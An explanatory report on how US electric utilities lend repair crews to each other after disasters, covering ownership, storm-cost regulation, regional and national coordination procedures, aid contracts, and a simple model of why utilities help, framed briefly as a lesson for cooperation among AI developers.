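# Electricity Sector Mutual Assistance and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council

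## Who owns the American power grid, and who repairs it?

Hurricane Isaias struck the Florida Panhandle and southern Alabama on Friday, 9 October 2026, and outages peaked at about 950,000 customers across the Southeast, according to Walton (2026), in *160K customers without power in Southeastern US*. By the following Thursday, 115 workers from SWEPCO, an electric company that serves parts of Arkansas, Louisiana and Texas, were replacing poles and wire in two Panhandle towns for another company, Florida Power & Light (FPL). They were living in FPL's base camp with thousands of other utility workers, according to SWEPCO's account in The Gilmer Mirror's *‘It’s What We Do’* (2026).

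Under mutual assistance, or mutual aid, one utility voluntarily lends crews and equipment to another after a disaster, and the borrower pays the costs. American utilities have done this for decades through networks they run themselves. For disasters and attacks of national scale, utility chief executives and the heads of the industry's trade associations also work with senior federal officials through a standing body, the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC). The American Public Power Association (APPA), which has a seat on the council, describes it as the industry's principal liaison with the federal government on such threats.

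Companies take part in both arrangements voluntarily, which gives rival AI developers a reason to study them. A company that builds one of the most capable general-purpose AI models could face an emergency it cannot handle alone, and its competitors would have much of the expertise it needed. Whether those competitors could help on terms like the utilities', or government would have to direct the help, depends on what makes the utilities' terms work. That in turn depends largely on who owns the grid and how the owners get paid.

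### Three kinds of utility

No single company or agency owns the American grid. In 2024, 3,371 electricity providers served about 170 million customers, according to federal data in APPA's *2026 Public Power Statistical Report*. A customer is an account, usually a household or a business, so the number of people served is about twice as large. Three kinds of utility serve about 94% of customers.

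| Kind of utility | Who owns it | Number (2024) | Customers (2024) | Share of customers | Trade association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned utility | Shareholders | 174 | 112.5 million | 66.2% | Edison Electric Institute (EEI) |
| Public power utility | A city or other public body | 1,998 | 25.5 million | 15.0% | American Public Power Association (APPA) |
| Electric cooperative | Its customers | 859 | 22.5 million | 13.2% | National Rural Electric Cooperative Association (NRECA) |

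Most of the remaining customers buy from power marketers, firms that sell electricity without owning the local wires.

The utilities differ enormously in size. The average investor-owned utility has about 646,000 customers, the average cooperative 26,000 and the average public power utility under 13,000. About two-thirds of public power utilities have 4,000 customers or fewer, and only 30 have more than 100,000. A utility with 4,000 customers is unlikely to employ all the line crews it would need after a hurricane, and it would have no work for them in a quiet year.

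SWEPCO and FPL are both investor-owned. SWEPCO belongs to American Electric Power, which has 5.6 million customers in 11 states, and FPL serves more than 12 million people. The Edison Electric Institute (EEI), founded in 1933, represents all the investor-owned companies and says they serve nearly 250 million people. It also runs their mutual assistance programme, which its *Understanding the Electric Power Industry’s Response and Restoration Process* describes as a voluntary partnership. Most of the programme's agreements operate through six Regional Mutual Assistance Groups.

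Public power utilities answer to their communities and have no shareholders to pay. The largest, in Los Angeles and Puerto Rico, have about 1.5 million customers each. Kissimmee Utility Authority in central Florida is large for a public power utility, with about 92,000 customers. It too sent crews to the Panhandle after Isaias, according to WFTV's *Hurricane Isaias* (2026).

Cooperatives are also nonprofit, but their customers own them as members and buy power at cost. They developed mostly in rural areas and serve 42 million people in 48 states, according to NRECA's *Electric Cooperative Fact Sheet*. NRECA counts 830 distribution cooperatives, which deliver power to homes, and 60 generation and transmission cooperatives, which supply the distributors wholesale. (Its total differs from the 859 in the table, which comes from federal filings.) Cooperatives also lend each other workers. After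 Hurricane Isaias, Rappahannock Electric Cooperative in Virginia sent five crews and two fleet employees to Wiregrass Electric Cooperative in Hartford, Alabama, according to Scott's *Powering Recovery Together After Hurricane Isaias* (2026).

Storms affect the three groups unequally. In 2024, a year with several major hurricanes, the average American customer went without power for 8.7 hours, including 2.8 hours outside major events. Roughly two-thirds of the lost time therefore came from the events mutual assistance exists for. Cooperative customers lost 12.1 hours, customers of investor-owned companies 9.2 and public power customers 2.8. APPA cites these numbers in favour of public ownership, and its members also do well on ordinary days. But geography probably explains part of the gap, since town utilities have short lines, while rural cooperatives have long ones that run past many trees.

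### Local monopoly and the bill for a storm

A utility usually has no competitor for the wires in its territory. Economists call the local network a natural monopoly because one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *PA Future Utility Part I Background on Electric Utility Regulation* notes that if two companies each ran lines to every house, customers would pay for both sets. A household with only one seller has little bargaining power, and the Regulatory Assistance Project's *Electricity Regulation in the US* traces the growth of regulation to that imbalance.

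Regulators often call the resulting bargain the regulatory compact. According to *History of Utility Regulation and Regulatory Agencies*, from NARUC, the association of state utility regulators, the state grants the company a protected monopoly in a defined service territory, and the company accepts oversight in return. State commissions set the rates that investor-owned companies charge for local delivery, while a federal commission regulates interstate transmission (Joskow and Schmalensee 2024). City councils and elected boards mostly set the rates of public power utilities and cooperatives.

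Elsewhere in the industry, generators compete to sell wholesale power, and about 17 million customers of investor-owned utilities buy their electricity from one supplier and have it delivered by another. But neither SWEPCO nor FPL can gain the other's customers by letting the other's lines stay down. Two AI developers selling to the same users, by contrast, can take customers from each other.

Regulation also determines who pays for storm costs. Ordinary rates cover the costs of an ordinary year, so after a hurricane an investor-owned utility asks its state commission to let it charge customers extra. On 29 October 2024, FPL asked to collect $1.2 billion after hurricanes Debby, Helene and Milton hit Florida that year. In December the commission approved a temporary charge, subject to refund, that added about $12 to the average monthly bill during 2025, WGCU (2026) reported. The money paid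 for the repairs and helped refill FPL's $150 million storm reserve.

The detailed check of the costs came afterwards. Florida's rule lets a utility recover only "reasonable and prudent" costs above its normal spending. FPL calculated the excess for contractors by comparing spending in the storm months with the average for the same months in the previous three years. The accounting firm Deloitte examined the Milton costs, and the Office of Public Counsel, which represents customers in Florida rate cases, reviewed the company's evidence.

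The Florida Public Service Commission's *Order Approving Florida Power & Light Company’s Storm Restoration Costs* (2026) put total spending at $1.176 billion. The commission removed $131 million for new equipment, which FPL records as long-term investment, and about $11 million that FPL would have spent anyway. After a small further adjustment, and with interest and the reserve top-up added, customers owed $1.125 billion. They had already paid $1.205 billion, so the commission directed FPL to return about $80 million with interest. FPL (2026) put the refund at about $8 for a typical household.

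The same accounts show how much of a big repair job outsiders do. FPL's own regular and overtime pay for the three storms was about $64 million. Contractors, a category in which FPL includes other utilities' crews, cost $625 million, more than half of the total. The commission did not separate those crews from commercial line contractors, so the share that went to mutual assistance is unknown. Logistics such as staging sites, meals, lodging and buses cost another $182 million. For Milton alone, FPL assembled more than 20,000 workers from 41 states and Canada. Regulators and customer advocates look closely at these bills. An earlier settlement requires FPL to calculate how fast travelling crews drive, and in 2026 the Office of Public Counsel agreed that the company could try paying vendors by the mile to avoid that work.

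Recovery of storm costs is not automatic, and it can be slow. Connecticut's regulator accepted that Eversource, an investor-owned utility, had prudently spent about $861.5 million on 43 major storms between 2018 and 2023. It refused Eversource's request for another $396.7 million to cover the cost of financing that spending, according to Hartford Business Journal's *PURA finalizes decision denying Eversource nearly $400M in storm financing costs*. Some states ease the effect on customers through securitization, in which the utility recovers the cost by issuing low-interest, long-term bonds that customers repay over years. South Carolina approved such a plan for Duke Energy after Helene, as T&D World's *South Carolina Regulators Approve Duke Energy Proposals Affecting Customer Bills* reported. On the whole, though, an investor-owned utility that borrows crews can expect its customers to cover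 the bill if it kept good records and did not overspend.

### What the federal bodies do

Washington has a smaller part in all this than a newcomer might expect, and several bodies share it.

The Department of Energy (DOE) is the Sector Risk Management Agency for energy, the federal agency that works with the industry on security. It can also issue emergency orders to keep the grid stable, and according to APPA it did so eight times during Winter Storm Fern in early 2026. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private nonprofit, writes and enforces reliability rules for the high-voltage grid under FERC's supervision. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates federal disaster relief. After a major disaster declaration, it reimburses public power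 utilities and cooperatives, but not investor-owned companies, for a large share of their repair costs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns infrastructure owners about cyber and physical threats and helps them prepare, mostly through voluntary programmes.

The job of putting the wires back up still falls to the utility that owns them.

### The order of restoration

Utilities do not repair damage in the order in which customers report it. Before anything else they make sure that no current is flowing through fallen lines, which can kill people and start fires. EEI then gives six steps:

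1. Power plants.
2. High-voltage transmission lines, which carry power over long distances to thousands of customers.
3. Substations, which feed the local distribution lines.
4. Emergency services and places critical to public health, such as hospitals, police and fire stations, and water plants.
5. Large service areas, beginning with the lines that will bring back the most customers in the least time.
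6. Individual homes and small groups of customers.

The first three steps on the list must follow the path electricity takes to a house, from a plant through a transmission line and a substation. If a crew rebuilds a street before the substation works, the street stays dark. From the fourth step on, the order is a choice about whose need comes first and how to get the most from each hour of a crew's time. A family at the end of a damaged side road can therefore wait for days while crews drive past to other jobs, even though no one has made a mistake.

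After Winter Storm Fern, Nashville Electric Service, a public power utility, told customers that its lineworkers start with critical services such as hospitals. It also said the storm had broken more than 700 poles, each of which takes significant time to replace.

The late steps of restoration need the most workers because the damage is scattered over thousands of places, and much of the work borrowed crews do is this kind of repair. Hurricane Isaias followed this pattern. On the Sunday after landfall, Governor Ron DeSantis said power was back for 200,000 customers (Harter, 2026, *Hurricane Isaias response*). By Monday the number of customers without power across the Southeast had fallen to 160,000. On Thursday the SWEPCO crews were still setting poles and stringing wire in the Panhandle towns of Pace and Milton, one neighbourhood at a time.

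## How does one utility borrow crews from another?

A utility often asks for crews before there is any damage to repair. On 26 August 2020, hours before Hurricane Laura reached the Gulf Coast, workers from at least 26 states, Washington, D.C. and Canada were already on the road to help, according to Edison Electric Institute's *Hurricane Laura* (2020). Asking early gets crews there sooner, but the requesting utility is relying on a forecast and pays for their trip even if the storm turns away.

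Investor-owned companies make most of these requests through a Regional Mutual Assistance Group (RMAG). In the industry's terms, the requesting company asks for workers and the responding company sends them. The Southeastern Electric Exchange's *2016 Mutual Assistance Procedures and Guidelines* (2016) describes the process in detail. The Exchange is the regional group for the Southeast. Its members wrote the procedures and can change them by a three-quarters vote, with one vote per company.

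### From forecast to invoice

The company that expects the storm first usually asks for a conference call of all the Exchange's members if it thinks it will need more help than its neighbours can give. It must be ready to pay for the crews it gets on the call. If only one company is in the storm's path and the repairs will be short, it may call its neighbours directly, after checking with the Exchange that no other member needs them.

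A moderator, usually the Exchange's executive director, reads the roll. The members hear the weather forecast, an estimate of the damage and its timing, and the number of workers the requesting company needs. Other members in the storm's path add their own estimates, and members with a different forecast can raise it. The moderator then asks each remaining member how many workers it can offer once its own territory is out of danger. Members bring these numbers to the call for line crews, tree trimmers and damage assessors, with the earliest date each group could leave.

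If several companies need help, they divide the offered crews among themselves. The Exchange's coordinator moderates the discussion but does not decide who gets the crews. The companies compare how much of its network each expects to lose, how long customers will have been without power, which company the storm will hit first, how far the crews must drive, and what help each can get from outside the Exchange. No member may send a crew until a requesting company has confirmed that it wants one. This presumably stops a well-connected company from taking the nearest crews before the others have spoken.

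The two companies then arrange the trip directly. The requesting company describes the damage and working conditions, names a contact and asks state transport officials for exemptions from trucking rules. The responding company sends a form with details of its team before the trucks leave. Crews may stop at a staging area in the territory of a member outside the storm's path, so that they are close by but safe. If several requesting companies use the same staging area, they share its cost according to how many workers each had there.

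When the crews arrive, the host company gives them any safety training they need and an overview of its equipment, according to the Edison Electric Institute. The crews follow their own employer's safety rules, which they know by habit, but they follow the host's rules for switching and tagging. This is the procedure for cutting power to a stretch of line and labelling the switch so that nobody turns it back on while someone is working there. If two crews on one line used different tags, one could electrocute the other. However, the Exchange does not require a crew to follow a host's switching procedure that violates the crew's own safety rules.

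The requesting company decides what the crews repair and in what order. It gives instructions to the responding company's supervisors, who pass them on to their workers. It also supplies materials, fuel, food, lodging and, where necessary, a local guide with a radio or phone. The workers remain employees of the company that sent them, on their usual pay and conditions.

A borrowed crew should generally stay no more than 14 days, including travel. If the job takes longer, the responding company usually sends a fresh crew.

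A requesting company can't keep borrowed crews for as long as it has any work for them. When a storm has hit more than one member, each requesting company must give the Exchange 48 hours' notice before releasing crews, including their names, numbers and specialties, so that another company can claim them. If a second storm arrives, or a hurricane makes a second landfall, the first company may not keep crews just for routine maintenance, street lights or cleanup. The companies hold another call to reassign the workers, and the company that receives them pays for them from the moment of reassignment.

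If a storm threatens its own system, the responding company can recall any or all of its workers early without the requesting company's consent. The requesting company pays for the crews' trip home and keeps paying until their trucks are clean and restocked.

The responding company should send a preliminary invoice, with daily records of time and expenses, within 60 days of the crews' release, and a final invoice within another 90 days. The requesting company pays each invoice within 60 days of receiving it, so the companies may still be settling accounts more than six months after power is restored.

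### The contract

Members of the Exchange follow its procedures without a formal contract. For lending across the whole country, companies can sign the Edison Electric Institute's *Mutual Assistance Agreement*. Once a company has signed, the agreement's principles govern its borrowing from and lending to any other signatory, unless the two already have a different agreement. Two companies that have never dealt with each other can therefore start work without involving their lawyers. A company can withdraw at any time.

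Public power utilities and cooperatives use a separate, one-page contract, which appears in the American Public Power Association's *National Mutual Aid Agreement* (2024). APPA and NRECA developed it in the early 1990s, and more than 2,000 organizations have signed it.

| Question | Investor-owned companies (EEI principles) | Public power and cooperatives (APPA and NRECA agreement) |
|---|---|---|
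| Must a company send crews? | No. The responding company alone decides | No. The responding utility alone decides |
| What does the requesting company pay? | All costs, including wages, benefits, travel, damaged equipment and overhead | Labour under the responding utility's standard practices, equipment and transport at customary rates, and the actual cost of meals and lodging |
| Who pays if the work injures someone or damages property? | The requesting company, unless the responding company's gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused the harm | No term |
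| When can the crews go home? | Whenever the responding company decides | No term |
| What is the deadline for the bill? | The requesting company pays within 60 days of the final invoice | The responding utility sends its invoice within 90 days of the crews' return |

Signing a mutual aid agreement does not oblige anyone to give or receive aid, according to FEMA's training page *Mutual Aid and Assistance*, which calls the agreement a tool to use if an incident creates the need. Members of an RMAG do make a softer promise, to send workers "when possible". Signing mainly settles questions of payment and liability that would otherwise delay the crews.

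The responding company should neither gain nor lose money by lending crews, which the Southeastern Electric Exchange describes as a not-for-profit activity. The requesting company pays the costs from when the responding company first spends money on the request, even if it is only loading trucks and waiting for instructions, until the equipment is ready for normal work again. If the requesting company sends the crews home before they have repaired anything, it still pays for their preparation and travel. The responding company loses the use of those workers for up to two weeks and is not reimbursed for the work they leave undone at home.

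The liability term favors the responding company. Under the EEI principles, if a borrowed crew carelessly drops a pole on a parked car, the requesting company pays for the car and handles the lawsuit at its own expense. If a borrowed worker is hurt, the requesting company also reimburses the responding company for workers' compensation. Only gross negligence or wilful misconduct by the responding company shifts the cost back. This makes sense because a company that earns nothing from the work would have good reason to stay home if one accident could expose it to a lawsuit in a distant state.

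The one-page agreement does not allocate risk and liability, which is probably the biggest gap in the public power contract. The supplementary principles that APPA offers its members state that they do not allocate them either, so utilities must rely on other agreements or on the law that applies where an accident happens.

### Contractors

Much of the borrowed workforce works for commercial firms that utilities hire year-round for line work and tree trimming. When utilities lend workers, they offer some of these contractors along with their own employees.

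Contractors work under different terms. Under the EEI principles, a company the storm missed should consider releasing its contractors and should pass their contact details to the requesting company, which then negotiates with them directly. The no-profit rule applies to the responding utility but not to contractors, who can charge commercial prices.

The Exchange tries to apply the same system to contractors. Members count them when they make offers on the call, and the ban on sending crews early covers them too. Once the call has assigned a contractor's crews, the utility that was using them tells the contractor to expect a request and encourages it to accept, but can't require it to because the contractor is a separate business. A utility that has sent contractors as part of its own team can recall them along with its employees.

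The distinction between the two groups matters when judging how much utilities help each other, but accounts like FPL's do not make it.

### What the money buys

A simple example shows why a utility would accept these terms. All of its figures are invented.

A hurricane leaves a utility with 20,000 repair jobs. A crew of five workers can finish four jobs a day, so the utility's own 150 crews can finish 600, and the last customer waits 33 days. With 1,000 borrowed crews as well, the utility can finish 4,600 jobs a day, and the last customer waits just over four days.

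If each borrowed worker costs $1,500 a day, including pay, equipment, food and lodging, the 5,000 workers in the 1,000 crews cost $7.5 million a day. If the crews also drive for one day each way at the same rate, five days of work, the last only partly full, and two days of travel cost $52.5 million.

| Crews borrowed | Jobs finished per day | Time to finish | Days billed, travel included | Bill for borrowed crews |
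|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 33 days | 0 | $0 |
| 1,000 | 4,600 | Just over 4 days | 7 | $52.5 million |
| 2,000 | 8,600 | Just over 2 days | 5 | $75 million |

The repair work is the same in every row. At four jobs per crew per day, 20,000 jobs take 5,000 crew-days, whether 150 crews do them or 2,150. Borrowing crews gets the work done sooner but uses more crew time, mostly for travel. If 1,000 crews spend two days on the road, they use 2,000 crew-days without repairing anything.

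The returns also shrink quickly. The first 1,000 borrowed crews save 29 days, while the next 1,000 save about two more and cost another $22.5 million. The second group would probably save even less, because the example assumes that every crew works at full speed from the first morning. Crews need materials, directions and somewhere to sleep, and the host can run short of all of them.

### How public power and cooperatives organize help

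Public power utilities and cooperatives have too many members for a single conference call, so they work state by state.

Under the American Public Power Association (APPA)'s *Public Power Mutual Aid Playbook* (2024), a town utility that needs help contacts its state's coordinator, who may work for another utility or a state association. The utility lists the workers and equipment it needs and updates the list at least daily, according to APPA's *Utility Coordination Job Aid*. The state coordinator checks and combines the requests, then looks for utilities in the state with crews to spare. If there aren't enough, the state coordinator contacts coordinators in neighbouring states. If that fails too, an APPA employee who acts as national coordinator sets up nationwide calls. APPA aims to manage each event as locally as possible, and grades events from Level 1, which a single utility can handle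 alone, to Level 4, a national event.

A small town's utility with one line crew may not be able to send a useful team to another utility, so state coordinators help several utilities combine their workers into one group that can travel and work together.

Cooperatives borrow crews through their statewide associations, where storm coordinators match crews to requests. NRECA's *Electric Cooperative Mutual Assistance* (2022) describes the national body's role as coordination rather than operation. NRECA keeps the signed agreements and deals with the Department of Energy. Because cooperatives built their lines to common federal standards, a crew from any of them can recognize how another's network fits together, an advantage that investor-owned companies may lack.

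The state coordinators also know each other. In August 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew, cooperatives on the Gulf Coast were still sorting through federal paperwork from the storm. Coordinators from Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama met in Biloxi, Mississippi, to find a better way to work. The meeting became an annual event and grew to about 20 state associations, though it still has no charter. Partly because of it, the coordinators have a good idea before a storm arrives of how many people other states can send. Louisiana's cooperatives can often send about 80, and Missouri's have committed about 300.

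### Who can claim the money back from FEMA

Among utilities, only public power systems and cooperatives can claim storm costs back from FEMA under the Stafford Act, the main federal law on disaster relief. According to NRECA, damage to cooperatives' networks counts towards the estimate a governor uses to request the necessary disaster declaration.

FEMA won't consider paying for crews from another state unless the utilities had an agreement in place beforehand. This is a strong reason for a small utility to sign the one-page agreement even if it never expects to lend crews. Signing doesn't guarantee reimbursement, which can depend on the circumstances, according to American Public Power Association guidance. Under the agreement, aid does not depend on a federal declaration or federal funds, so a utility that borrows crews owes the full bill even if FEMA pays nothing.

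The prospect of a FEMA claim shapes the paperwork, which is formidable. Under the American Public Power Association's *Mutual Aid Agreement Guiding Principles for Reimbursement and Documentation Matters* (2024), which utilities may choose to adopt, a responding utility records the following:

- each worker's name, position, pay rate, and regular and overtime hours for every day;
- what each crew did, and where, down to the pole number or address unless the requesting utility chose the location;
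- who drove each vehicle, who rode in it, and its odometer readings;
- itemized hotel bills with the names of the people in each room.

The principles also settle small questions that could otherwise strain relations between utilities. The requesting utility pays for hotel rooms shared by two workers, if such rooms are available. It does not pay for the minibar, alcohol, tobacco or tips above 20%. It pays to fly a worker home for a death or serious illness in the family but not for a wedding or a court date. It pays for crew swaps only if they are at least two weeks apart.

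Someone has evidently had each of these arguments before.

### When one region is not enough

A regional mutual assistance group (RMAG) can help only if some of its members have escaped the storm. Superstorm Sandy cut off power to about 10 million customers in 24 states in October 2012, and every RMAG was either hit by the storm or sending help. According to the Edison Electric Institute, the investor-owned utilities had no national procedure for dividing crews at that scale, and they concluded that the Northeast had too many small groups.

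There were nine regional mutual assistance groups before three of them merged in 2013. *Update on the Industry's Partnership with Government on Power Restoration and Resiliency* (Owens, 2014) lists the Southeastern Electric Exchange and the Great Lakes, Midwest, Texas, Western, Wisconsin, New York, Northeast and Mid-Atlantic groups. The last three, all in the Northeast, finished merging into the North Atlantic Mutual Assistance Group in September 2013, which left seven groups. The merged group had 21 companies in 13 states, the District of Columbia and four Canadian provinces. It can handle more storms with its own members' crews, without negotiating across several regions. EEI now counts six groups, but its January 2026 guide to restoration does not explain how seven became six.

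In the same month as the merger, EEI's board approved a framework for National Response Events (NREs). A disaster or an attack qualifies if it cuts off power to a large population or across several regions, or if forecasters expect it to, and if the repairs need crews from more than one RMAG. EEI's examples are a major hurricane, an earthquake and an act of war. The definition sets no minimum number of customers affected, so the designation depends on judgement.

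The National Response Executive Committee, a rotating group of senior executives from all regions, oversees an NRE. It activates the National Mutual Assistance Resource Team, which weighs the requests and assigns workers in coordination with the RMAGs. The Southeastern Electric Exchange, for example, names its two top staff members and two people from its member companies to the team.

Under an NRE, EEI members pool all their available company crews, contractors and spare materials. Companies still keep the commitments they made before the declaration, but the team can then send any available crew to any region. A southeastern crew might go to another region while the Southeast is repairing its own damage.

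The pool does not require a company to lend workers. A company still reports how many it can spare and can recall them, but it no longer decides with its regional neighbours where they go.

To divide the pool, the team uses an online tool called RAMP-UP, which regional groups can also use for smaller events. According to ARCOS's *User Documentation*, the software company's guide to the tool, companies that need help enter the number of workers they need, customers without power and separate faults. Other companies enter the workers they can offer. They can also enter workers they are holding back, but must give a reason and an expected release date, which makes it harder to hold back spare crews unnoticed.

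The software then calculates an "equitable share" for each requesting company. The calculation excludes outages before a storm hits and includes them once the damage is known. It also adjusts for crews that a company has already received. In another invented example, 1,000 workers are available in total and three companies' fair shares are 500, 300 and 200. The first two companies already have 100 workers each, while the third asked early and has 260, which is 60 more than its share. The software assigns the third company no more workers and subtracts the extra 60 proportionally from what the other two would have received. The first company gets 360 more workers instead of 400, and the second gets 180 instead of 200. The third company keeps its extra 60, so there is still some reward for asking early.

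These shares are only a guide. People match offers to requests by hand, and in an NRE they do so twice, first assigning crews to regions and then to companies within each region. Borrowed workers return to the pool when the company using them releases them, unless their own employer has recalled them.

EEI does not seem to publish a list of NREs, so it is hard to find out which storms have been designated as one. The best evidence is *Maintaining a Flexible and Effective Mutual Assistance System*, a 2020 article in Electric Perspectives by Leo Denault, then chief executive of Entergy, an investor-owned company on the Gulf Coast. Denault wrote that companies used the NRE framework for hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017, but he did not give the date or terms of any formal declaration. In 2019 the industry split the designation into two levels. Level 1 gives extra support when an event affects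 only one region, and Level 2 allows crews to be allocated nationally. Since then, a storm could be an NRE without companies pooling their crews nationally.

A huge response can happen without a National Response Event (NRE). More than 46,000 workers went to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, eight years before the designation existed.

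## Why do utilities help each other without being ordered to?

Neither of the standard contracts obliges a utility to send crews, but utilities send them anyway. John Quackenbush, a former chairman of Michigan's utility regulator, wrote in DC Journal that utilities had more than 65,000 workers from at least 44 states in position for Winter Storm Fern in early 2026. Professional pride surely explains some of this. But investor-owned companies have been lending crews regionally since 1950, according to the ASAE Foundation's *Joining Forces for Disaster Recovery*, and a practice that has lasted this long probably benefits them too.

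### What a refusal would save

Because utilities have local monopolies, they lack the usual commercial reason to leave another company in trouble. That doesn't give them a reason to help, though, and a utility could still keep its crews at home.

Reimbursement removes most of the cost of sending crews to another utility. *Direct Testimony of Derek HasBrouck* compares the hourly rates that CenterPoint, Houston's electric utility, paid after Hurricane Beryl in July 2024. One utility that lent crews charged $240 an hour for a lineworker on double time, about twice what CenterPoint's own lineworkers cost. The lender had set that rate to recover its costs. It couldn't bill for the work its crews left undone at home or for the risk of a storm there while they were away.

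The borrower can accept such terms because its customers usually pay the costs. CT Mirror (2026) reported that in the Eversource case, Connecticut's regulator approved nearly 90% of the costs other than interest.

### Getting the help back

A utility that helps others this year may need help itself next year. One autumn, Austin Energy, the city-owned utility in Austin, Texas, sent crews to help Jacksonville's utility in Florida after a hurricane. A few months later, an ice storm caused about 113,000 outages in Austin, and New Braunfels Utilities was among the neighbours that sent crews, according to T&D World's *Austin Energy Responds to Winter Ice Storm*.

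A small model with invented numbers illustrates when that prospect is enough. It has two utilities and divides time into years.

- **b** is what the help is worth to the stricken company after it has paid the helper's bill.
- **c** is the cost that the helper bears and nobody reimburses.
- **p** is the chance, in any year, that a given one of the two companies needs help that the other can give.
- **d** is the weight a company puts on next year compared with this year. If d is 0.9, a benefit of 100 next year counts as 90 today. A company that is impatient, or that expects the arrangement to end soon, has a lower d.

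Suppose each company helps as long as the other always has, and a single refusal ends the arrangement for good. A company that refuses today saves c. A company that helps keeps the arrangement alive, and in each later year it has a chance p of receiving b and the same chance p of having to pay c. The arrangement is therefore worth p × (b − c) a year. Next year's value counts with weight d, the year after with d², and so on, and the sum d + d² + d³ + … equals d/(1 − d). Helping pays if

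c ≤ [d/(1 − d)] × p × (b − c)

With b = 100, c = 5 and p = 0.1, the arrangement is worth 9.5 a year, and helping is worthwhile if d is at least about 0.35, meaning that the company values next year at little more than a third of this year. Utilities are probably far more patient than that. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year has a d of about 0.91, and a utility with a protected territory can expect to have the same neighbours for decades.

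In the model, reimbursement also makes the arrangement easier to sustain by reducing what the helper saves by refusing. If the borrower stopped paying 45 of the helper's costs, c would rise from 5 to 50 and b from 100 to 145. The companies' combined gain, b − c, would still be 95, but the helper would save ten times as much by refusing, and the lowest d that keeps the arrangement going would rise to about 0.84.

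| Case | b | c | p | Lowest d, rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower pays, storms mostly separate | 100 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Borrower pays, storms mostly shared | 100 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Borrower pays much less, storms mostly separate | 145 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| Borrower pays much less, storms mostly shared | 145 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

A utility with a d of 0.91 would help in every case but the last.

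For b to be large, borrowed crews must be useful soon after they arrive. Utilities' skills and equipment are similar enough that visiting crews can start after a short briefing, but the match is imperfect. HasBrouck described CenterPoint's own lineworkers as its most valuable because they knew the system and already had the company's certification for isolating lines, and CenterPoint repaired its high-voltage transmission lines without borrowed crews.

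Two distant utilities may need each other so rarely that the condition fails for them as a pair. If p is 0.005, d must be at least 0.92. Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012), in *Social Capital and Social Quilts*, found that two people who meet too rarely to keep exchanging favours on their own can do so if a refusal would also lose them other relationships. On a regional conference call, every member hears what the others offer, so a refusal can similarly damage a utility's relationships with other members. If a refusal lost a company the help of ten such partners, each needing help in different storms, the required d would fall to about 0.52.

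The model in *A model of informal favor exchange on networks* (Masson, Choi and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to how utilities behave. The cost of a favour varies, and members must help only when it is below an agreed threshold. The group excludes anyone who refuses a favour below the threshold or won't join in the punishment. The regional groups' promise to send workers "when possible" works like such a threshold. But the contracts leave the decision to the responding company, so any punishment would have to be informal, perhaps a slower answer next time, and outsiders would struggle to detect it. The models explain why helping can benefit a utility, but they don't prove that utilities help for that reason. In *Electric Perspectives*, Entergy's Leo Denault credited trust and communication built up over a decade.

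Utilities also have to make some effort to become familiar with each other. After Hurricane Beryl, staff of the Public Utility Commission of Texas recommended that utilities include neighbouring utilities in their annual storm drills. Some had kept the drills internal and so could not properly test their emergency plans, according to the commission's *Investigation of Emergency Preparedness and Response by Utilities in Houston* (2024).

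### When storms strike together

In the condition, p is the chance of needing help *that the other company can give*. If a utility expects a severe storm once in ten years, but four out of five of them also hit its neighbour, p is 0.02 instead of 0.1, as in the second row of the table.

The cost of helping also rises. A utility whose own customers are without power gives up far more than 5 by sending its crews away. If c exceeds b, the right-hand side of the condition is negative, so no amount of patience makes helping worthwhile. The crews should stay in that case, because they would do more good at home.

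Four days before Superstorm Sandy struck, Consolidated Edison, New York City's utility, asked other companies for 1,800 line workers and got 32. Three days later it asked for 2,500 and got 171, according to Claims Journal's *Utilities Lack Personnel to Handle Next Storm* (2013). American Electric Power was one of several companies that kept their crews at home until the storm had hit. Its chief operating officer said nobody would send workers to New York four days ahead without knowing where the storm would come ashore.

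AEP was probably not shirking. Several days out, a forecast threatens many more companies than the storm will eventually hit, and each has good reason to wait. Con Edison got help later and finished its repairs with 5,600 mutual aid workers and contractors. Before two of three major storms in Missouri in 2006 and 2007, utilities in the storm's path also held their crews until the weather had passed, and Ameren's Missouri utility still had no difficulty getting help. But borrowed crews are most valuable when they start early, and waiting prevents that.

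The shortage before Hurricane Irma in 2017 was larger. On 8 September, the day before the storm began to affect FPL, members of the Southeastern Electric Exchange asked for over 8,000 more line workers than were available. Most utilities in the Southeast were holding their own crews for Irma, and other crews were still repairing damage from Hurricane Harvey in Texas. These figures come from testimony that Rubin (2019), a lawyer for FPL, filed with Florida's regulator. Mutual assistance is a kind of insurance, and like other insurance it works poorly when a disaster hits most members at once.

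### Who notices a refusal

Regulators examine how utilities use mutual assistance, but they mostly look at the company that needed help. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *PUC Issues Report on Pittsburgh Area Storm Event* (2026) reviewed the staffing and mutual aid practices of the utilities hit hardest by a windstorm on 29 April 2025. A company that declines to send crews to another state answers to its own state's commission, which may well prefer to keep the crews at home. Officials in states that were short of crews have complained, though. A Connecticut investigation into slow repairs after two storms in 2011 criticized the lack of aid from other utilities. After a windstorm in June 2012, Maryland's regulators asked whether other states had received an unfair share of line workers.

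In a 2019 settlement over the cost of Hurricane Irma, Florida Power & Light agreed to keep participating in the mutual assistance groups of the Southeastern Electric Exchange and the Edison Electric Institute, according to the Florida Public Service Commission's *Final Order Approving Stipulation and Settlement Agreement* (2019). The company can still refuse a particular request.

The public is more likely to notice when a utility helps than when it doesn't. Crews from far away get thanked in the newspapers, and a company that stays home seldom has to explain itself as AEP did. The opinion of the other utilities on the call matters most, and they will remember which companies helped and which did not.

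### Crews that follow the price

A contractor has no electricity customers of its own and never needs a crew in return. In the model its p is zero, so it comes for pay rather than a promise of future help.

That matters because much mutual assistance is hired labour. Duquesne Light (2025), Pittsburgh's utility, listed 486 workers under "mutual assistance" in its report to the Pennsylvania regulator on the April 2025 storm. Of these, 80 came from another utility, AEP, and 406 from three outside firms. For a storm in March 2026, Duquesne Light (2026) listed 380 workers under the same heading, all from outside firms.

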